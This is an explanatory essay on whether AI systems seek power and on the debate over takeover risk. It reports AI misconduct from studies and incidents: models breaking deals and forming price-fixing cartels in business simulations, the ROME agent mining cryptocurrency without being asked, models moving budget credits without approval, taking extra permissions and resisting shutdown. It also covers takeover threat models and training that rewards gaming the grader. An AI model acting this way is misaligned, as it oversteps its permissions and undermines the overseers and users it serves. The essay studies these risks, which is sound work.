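Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). That article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give Opus 5's competition result as about $11,182, but this was its average when playing alone. In the competition itself, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

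The report of Opus 5's conduct came out five days after Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model that rarely deceives people in ordinary use may do so often when its only measure of success is a bank balance. The models were assigned to make money, so the experiment is better evidence of how they pursue it than of whether they would pursue it without being told to.

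Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan that comes closer to seeking control. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, where it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 had largely given up such tactics, so their use has not risen steadily from one model to the next.

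### Mining cryptocurrency on the training servers

The clearest case of an AI system taking resources without being asked to involves ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025). They trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning on tasks in an isolated computing environment.

An AI agent diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The team training it began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes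 in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the steps that caused it.

ROME had not been asked to mine cryptocurrency, and none of its tasks required it. *Let It Flow* describes such events as "instrumental side effects" of the training, but it does not identify anything the coins would have helped ROME do, so the label goes further than the evidence. The agent may instead have reproduced a pattern from its training text, since people who break into servers often use them for mining.

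*Let It Flow* also gives no count or rate of the incidents. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. If 100 attempts in a million had involved mining, the rate would be one in 10,000, and a test with a few thousand runs could easily miss the behavior. The team later wrote tasks with similar temptations and trained the agent on examples of safe responses.

### Scarce energy in a simulated world

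Researchers have also put models in simulated worlds where resources run out. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each move used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent with no energy died. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts described the world and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

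In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there is no energy source. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two of Google's Gemini models attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

These percentages rest on very few trials. They are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials for each model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the prompt called the situation a game. A gap that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the wording made no difference.

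A larger version of the world, with two energy-rich areas and a population cap, gives more direct evidence on whether agents keep seeking more resources. Agents running GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, which resembles Simon's satisficing. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which isn't hoarding but shows that even two models from one developer can respond differently to having enough energy.

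### The lesson of the chimpanzees

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that much of the research on misbehaving models repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

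Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also produced RepliBench. They do not dismiss the risk, but they object that researchers rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence and describe models as if they had human intentions. One of their examples is the well-known episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Accounts of the episode often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not.

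Some experiments also use leading prompts, which tell a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reveal an unethical way to do so. A model that takes this route may only be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which tells us little about how the actor behaves offstage. They suggest repeating such tests with a harmless cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between the two in the same way.

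The criticism applies more strongly to some of the evidence above than to the rest. GPT-4o's attacks took place in an obviously artificial world, and they became rarer when the prompt called it a game. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor is a single anecdote, although the count of cartels is not. The objection about role-play doesn't apply to ROME, because its developers were training a coding agent and had written no story about power. But without a rate or a comparison, the case shows only that such behaviour can happen.

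*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 study by Yufei He and colleagues, examined whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe its scenarios as narrow and say its results mix what models can do with what they tend to do.

### Tests with controls

Two studies from 2026 meet many of these objections. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made seven models the administrators of a Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as creating a user account or stopping a program that was overloading the processor. They counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources or permissions beyond what the job required, or resisted oversight or being shut down. Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive tasks under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

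Another AI model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. People reviewed the flagged tasks and agreed with 40 of the flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Resource acquisition, which includes hoarding and unnecessary data collection, averaged 0.87% before correction. Some models also resisted legitimate instructions to stop work, which the study scored separately.

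Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and often started on later jobs in the queue before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues think that some of this was confusion about the instructions. They also told models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests, to see whether the threat would increase power-seeking. With the threat alone, 7 of 700 tasks were flagged, compared with 14 of 700 without it. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, at 8.7% for tasks of 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% for those of five steps or fewer.

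To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, the researchers ordered one model to seek extra privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it catches blatant cases, but it may miss subtle ones. The researchers had also tuned it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator powers where such use was standard practice.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tests to find out why models take shortcuts. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short, and the model can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model can submit a computing job through someone else's account, which has a larger quota. Software checked what the model had done, so the results did not depend on a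 judge's reading of its intentions.

Each task came in eight versions that differed in one respect at a time, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The differences between the versions say more than the average. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Version | Rule on the shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
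|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | Works | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | Allowed | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Allowed | Works | 1 |
| Blocked procedure | Forbidden | Cannot succeed | 37 |

Telling a model that success was critical did not change how often it took the shortcut, but making success impossible without the shortcut raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. When the shortcut was allowed but served no purpose, models almost never took it. This supports part of the theory of instrumental goals, since the models took the shortcut mostly when it was useful to them.

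The 5.1% includes 18 cases in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The budget task and two tasks about maintenance and shutdown rules produced 73 of the 86 cases, so the figure does not measure how often models took resources. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

The models usually tried the official procedure first. In one run of the budget task where that procedure was blocked, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 made all the savings it safely could, was still 500 credits short and moved 500 credits from another team. It wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

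Simple measures also made the shortcut less common. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A system determined to gain resources would probably not have stopped so easily.

### Spending from users' accounts

While researchers test whether models take resources, companies are giving AI models access to a great deal of money. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Muse can book, buy and negotiate for its users (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). By 21 October, more than 10 million people had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*), and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping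 was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

OpenAI's equivalent, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that it was available only to subscribers paying $100 a month until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened it to those paying $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

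If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users made one $200 purchase a month through it, Muse would handle $500 million a month, or $6 billion a year. That would be less than 0.006% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. The money also stays in millions of separate accounts, and any user can disconnect the agent.

Access of this kind still gives influence to whoever shapes the agent's choices. If Muse redirected 1% of that spending to certain sellers, they would gain $60 million a year, and individual users would probably not notice. The influence belongs first to Meta, which plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. Meta is also working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard for customers' agents to deal directly with sellers' agents.

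Spending limits can loosen quickly when they block sales. In Muse's first week, purchases exceeded expectations, and Meta worked with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. The approval step in OpenAI's example may also weaken, because a user who approves every request has little reason to keep checking them. This would be a small version of the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

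### How far this is from a bid for everything

The amounts are tiny compared with the world's resources. Opus 5 multiplied its money about 22 times in a simulated year. At that rate, its $11,182 would take another three and a half years to reach $500 million, roughly a millionth of the world's private wealth. A small vending business has so few customers that even a strong human strategy would end the year at about $63,000. To keep growing, the system would have to move into larger markets, where it would face experienced competitors, regulators and banks.

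Even if models sought power in only 1.4% of tasks, as in the study of system administrators, a million tasks a day would produce about 14,000 incidents. Most would be as minor as an unnecessary permission, and they would amount to a bid for control only if the systems kept what they gained and used it to gain more.

The controlled tests found little sign of systems trying to accumulate resources. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took only 500, though a system trying to accumulate credits would have taken more. ROME's mining is harder to dismiss because no task required it, but it happened intermittently, with no clear pattern. The tests were also short, with at most 25 steps for each administrator's task, and Azarm and colleagues recommend trying tasks that last days or weeks. The vending simulations show that a model can pursue money through thousands of messages when that is its job, but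 there has been little testing of whether one would do so for as long without being asked.

An attempt to take control of all resources would probably also require many copies of an AI system to work together. The models in the July competition readily made agreements but broke them almost immediately, so they would have cooperated poorly in such an attempt. But Andon Labs scored each model on its own balance, which gave each an incentive to break agreements. Copies of one model with a shared goal would not have that incentive.

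## Whether the scenario is too speculative to act on

No AI system has come close to controlling all resources, so the case for worrying about it rests on theory and a few small incidents. Critics who think this is too little to act on raise several objections, and answering one may not answer the others. Some say that nobody can put a reliable probability on such an event, and some warn that a story made of many plausible steps sounds more likely than it is. Others argue that a tiny chance of a huge loss should not decide what people do, whatever the estimates. Some also fear that talk of takeover draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

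### Whether anyone can give a reliable probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has grounds for a figure such as a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades. They accept that a risk that high would make it a top priority for society.

Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar cases, which they call a *reference class*. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters could instead count the deaths AI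 has caused so far, but the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low risk, and that the estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Researchers can use a tested theory to estimate a risk even when they have no recorded cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them, because physical processes determine how frequency varies with size. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no one has a comparable model of either.

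That leaves the forecaster's record, which is much less informative about rare events than it seems. If two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, that one will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet their forecasts would differ on only about one question in a hundred, and their scores would differ very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

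The most elaborate attempt to collect estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so. Few changed their minds. The institute's follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to examine why they disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reports answers from 2,778 researchers.

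| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group in the follow-up | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the follow-up | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
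| AI researchers in the survey | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more and a quarter gave almost zero. In the survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, but only about 15% of those invited replied. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that all these figures are too high because of who gives them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

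The follow-up study found that much of the disagreement came from general views about the world, such as how fast societies change. But the two groups also identified evidence that would bring them closer to agreement. For example, independent evaluators might find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

None of these figures is a probability of sole control, since either sole control or extinction could happen without the other. The figures are also three or four years old, and AI has changed so much since then that the same people might answer quite differently.

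### Why refusing to estimate is also a choice

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that they make estimates too, in words rather than numbers. They call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks how much it would increase. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a given policy would raise it.

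She also thinks that changes in a forecast can be useful. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd of forecasters can follow a developing crisis, though these forecasters could watch troop movements and draw on many earlier wars. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that forecasters of AI takeover have neither kind of evidence.

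A policymaker may not need a precise number, however. Say that losing control of all resources would cost people at least one year of world output, about $100 trillion, and that some policy would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is *p*, the policy is worth at least

*p* × 0.01 × $100 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

At a cost of $1 billion, the policy is worthwhile if the risk, *p*, is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates are both above that, so the two groups could agree on the policy even though their estimates differ eightfold. At a cost of $100 billion, the risk would have to be above 10%, and both groups would reject the policy. Valuing the loss at one year's output is very cautious, and a higher value would lower both thresholds.

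The weak point in this calculation is the "hundredth of the risk". Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows the effects of such policies, and that some might make matters worse. They also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes the public a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. This political objection is serious when applied to banning open AI models, for example, but much weaker against paying for research or requiring companies to report incidents, which restrict hardly anyone.

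Numerical estimates can also mislead readers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not call even an estimate of 0.15% techno-optimistic. Readers need a comparison to interpret such a number, though a word such as "unlikely" would have hidden the disagreement altogether.

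### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor explained their view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

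They classify the sole-control scenario, in the form of the paperclip maximiser, as a *speculative risk*, meaning one that may turn out to be exactly zero and that further research could settle. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether one will start in the next decade.

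The asteroid is an odd example to use for setting speculative risks aside, because astronomers responded to the 2% risk by continuing to measure it, which cost little. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI risks, but they oppose drastic action before the evidence is available.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the scenario mainly because organisations test a technology on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but treat this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and better AI also helps to detect deception.

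The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this picture of cautious adoption. The group, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants specialised software for predicting sepsis has to hold meetings, make an official decision and train its doctors. But one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

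The argument from testing is especially hard to apply to AI companies, because a system runs on its developer's servers before any customer has tested it. ROME mined cryptocurrency during training. The firewall caught it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in layers of defence, but no customers had yet screened the system through gradual adoption.

Narayanan (2026) updated the position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July. He maintained that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Companies might use the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that only tries many small changes to its own design, which is far less than replacing hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Many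 obstacles also lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how clever its inventor is.

Narayanan also argued that creativity is hard to check automatically and therefore hard to train, and that language models seemed nowhere near the great flashes of scientific insight. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof weakens his claim about creativity, which he had offered as a hypothesis, but it doesn't make clinical trials any shorter. Clinical trials would slow a system trying to cure diseases, but a system seeking computers and money could break into servers without waiting for anyone's approval.

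Narayanan makes an exception for runaway improvement that could give one system a decisive lead. Someone could therefore accept his account of ordinary AI progress and still want to prepare for that exception.

### Long chains of plausible steps

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion.

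Stories about AI takeover often have many details of this kind. One safeguard is to write out each step and estimate its probability assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith (2021), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* for six steps that would have to occur by 2070. The outer columns below show how his answer changes if each of the first five estimates moves by 10 percentage points.

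| Step, given the earlier ones | 10 points lower | Carlsmith | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
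| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12.0% |

Few people could say whether their estimate for one of these steps should be 40% or 50%, but such differences can together change the total almost sevenfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he found reasonable, the total ran from about 0.1% to 40%. He reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to over 10%.

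Events since 2021 are mostly relevant to the first two steps. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan, and AI outperforms the best humans at some kinds of research. Someone who treats both steps as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures would get an overall probability of 9.9%.

His fifth step covers power shared among many AI systems, so sole control would need a further step. If a quarter of such outcomes ended with one agent in charge, the probability would fall from 5.1% to about 1.3%.

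Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a risk look too small. People are often reluctant to give any step a probability above 90%, so the estimate falls as the list gets longer. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and twenty give 12%, even if both lists describe the same events. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three steps instead of six. He again got about 5%, though he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

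A subtler mistake is to forget that the earlier steps have happened. Take four steps and two possible worlds, equally likely. In a careless world each step has a 90% chance, and in a careful one each has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 6%. But the true probability of all four is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

If the first step succeeds, that is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the other steps more likely. Someone who ignored this when estimating each step would understate the risk by a factor of five.

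A chain also describes only one way for something to happen. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because people might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. How much to add depends on how many other routes there are. Five other independent routes at 2% each would raise the total from 5% to 14%.

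Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from uncertainty about the steps. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the possible values range from minuscule to large. For example, if someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, although people are almost safe in one of the two cases. But a person who has to decide before finding out which case is real still faces about a 10% chance of disaster. The wide range is a good reason to do research that would narrow it, but not to act as if the lower figure were true.

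### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Some people would reject the whole calculation because it can give tiny probabilities too much weight. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, almost any probability of it seems to make preventing it everyone's top priority.

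Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the offer. If Pascal sees one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers, and the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, the expected gain is 1,000 days, so an agent that maximises expected utility would hand over the wallet.

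This reasoning has gone wrong, because the mugger has only made the promise bigger without offering any evidence. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion.

Most published estimates of AI risk are too high to ignore, even by Buffon's strict threshold of one in 10,000. The superforecasters' median was 38 times that threshold, and the follow-up sceptics' median was 12 times. But the threshold can also be applied to the chance that an action makes a difference, which is smaller. If the total risk was 0.1% and governments together could remove a tenth of it, they would have a one in 10,000 chance of averting disaster. The objection therefore doesn't apply to governments once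 the total risk reaches about 0.1%. It still applies to many individuals at higher levels of risk. A researcher who removed a ten-thousandth of a 1% risk would have a one in a million chance of making the difference. But individual voters and aircraft inspectors often face similarly small chances, and society would be worse off if they all ignored them.

At these levels, the argument also does not depend on counting trillions of future lives. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If a takeover would kill about half of the eight billion people alive, as Greenblatt guesses, that reduction would prevent four million deaths in expectation.

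Thorstad questions the other half of the calculation, the size of the loss. *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a simple model in which each century of human life has a value *v* and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = *v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. High risk makes the future less valuable because humanity, even if it survives this century, will probably die out soon afterwards.

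Now suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

so removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes it less valuable. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

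Pessimists can avoid this result by assuming that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200 centuries. The gain drops to about 27 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and back to about a tenth of one century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has little support. Someone who expects a well-designed AI system to end arms races and prevent other disasters might disagree, but that expectation is another speculative claim about AI.

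Thorstad's result undermines the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than, say, relieving poverty, but it does not reduce the value of the present century. A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount, and the four million expected deaths do not depend on what happens after 2100.

### Whether talk of takeover distracts from present harms

People who accept all of this may still think that discussing the scenario does harm. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Those problems included racial and gender bias and injuries from medical robots and self-driving cars. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise say that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation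 of AI's harms. They want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI.

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In all three experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

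This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another, although the experiments tested brief exposure to headlines, while real coverage goes on for years. But money and legislative time are closer to fixed quantities. A foundation with $100 million to spend on AI that gives $10 million more to research on takeover has $10 million less for research on bias. A parliament that spends a month on superintelligence may not reach a bill on automated hiring. Asking people how worried they are after they read a headline cannot show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow budgets and bills over several years and compare countries where takeover featured heavily in the debate with countries where it did not.

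The two concerns can also call for opposite policies, which is a stronger objection than a shortage of attention. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that if the danger is a superintelligence, it may be safest to let only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI. If the danger is that people will use AI to dominate or exploit others, concentrating it in a few companies increases the danger, and it may be better to make AI widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between these policies is unlikely to work.

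Other measures serve both aims. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. In Baum's example from research, engineers have to keep a drone designed to kill terrorists from killing civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade shares from attacking people. Both tasks involve preventing harmful side effects. Governments could adopt such measures first, without deciding which danger is greater.

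### Why informed people still disagree

Each side has an unflattering explanation for the other's views. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a LessWrong essay, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's work is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

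Both explanations may be right about some people, but neither helps to decide who is right about AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, finds self-interest too glib an explanation. Many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. Nielsen traces the disagreement to how much evidence people want before they are convinced, and how far they trust simple models. Two readers may understand the Bit Universe equally well, yet one may find it illuminating and the other childish.

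Nielsen compares the situation to climate science in the early 20th century. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet because they relied on different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and a consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Arrhenius's prediction of warming was speculative at the time, but correct. This doesn't show that people who worry about AI are also correct, since many early theories in other fields turned out to be wrong. Nielsen adds that AI may be harder to model than the climate, because people cannot foresee the decisive moves of a system more intelligent than they are.

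Nielsen also thinks the debate focuses too much on whether AI will escape human control. Some people find that implausible and so dismiss every existential risk from AI, although people could use the same systems to make terrible weapons. He fears that work on keeping AI obedient increases the danger by making AI more profitable, which speeds up its development. If he is right, a government could take the sole-control scenario seriously and still choose the wrong remedy.

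The arguments had become more urgent by late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. In November, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. His warning carries weight because he helped to invent the training methods he is worried about. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, it is still one expert's judgement, and governments would need to hear his reasons before they restricted anyone.

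In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a position between the two camps by separating where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. The people he has in mind expect AI to automate its own development within a few years, surpass the best humans soon afterwards and then transform the world very quickly. Someone who agrees with them about the direction and doubts the timetable would have little reason to support emergency measures this year, but good reason to want the problem of control solved at some point.

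How much evidence is enough also depends on what else people could do with their time and money. In the Future of Humanity Institute interview, Garfinkel said he would not feel comfortable urging people to spend millions or change careers if the whole case rested on a few recent blog posts. He still thought AI safety deserved more work, because few people were doing it, there were plausible ways for it to help, and he knew of no alternative that was certain to improve the long-term future.

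## When work done early pays, and when it is wasted

Anyone who decides that sole control by an AI system deserves some effort still has to decide when to make it. Researchers could start decades before anyone builds a dangerous system, or they could wait until such a system is close enough to study. The case for an early start has three premises:

1. Nobody can undo the loss.
2. The protective work takes longer than the warning people will get.
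3. Nobody knows when the dangerous system will arrive.

If all three premises are true, some of the work has to start before anyone can see the danger. Each one rules out a different reason to wait. If people could undo the loss, they could let the first failure happen and learn from it, as engineers have done with bridges. If the work were quick, they could begin at the first clear sign. If they knew the date, they could count back from it, starting ten years of work in 2040 for a system due in 2050.

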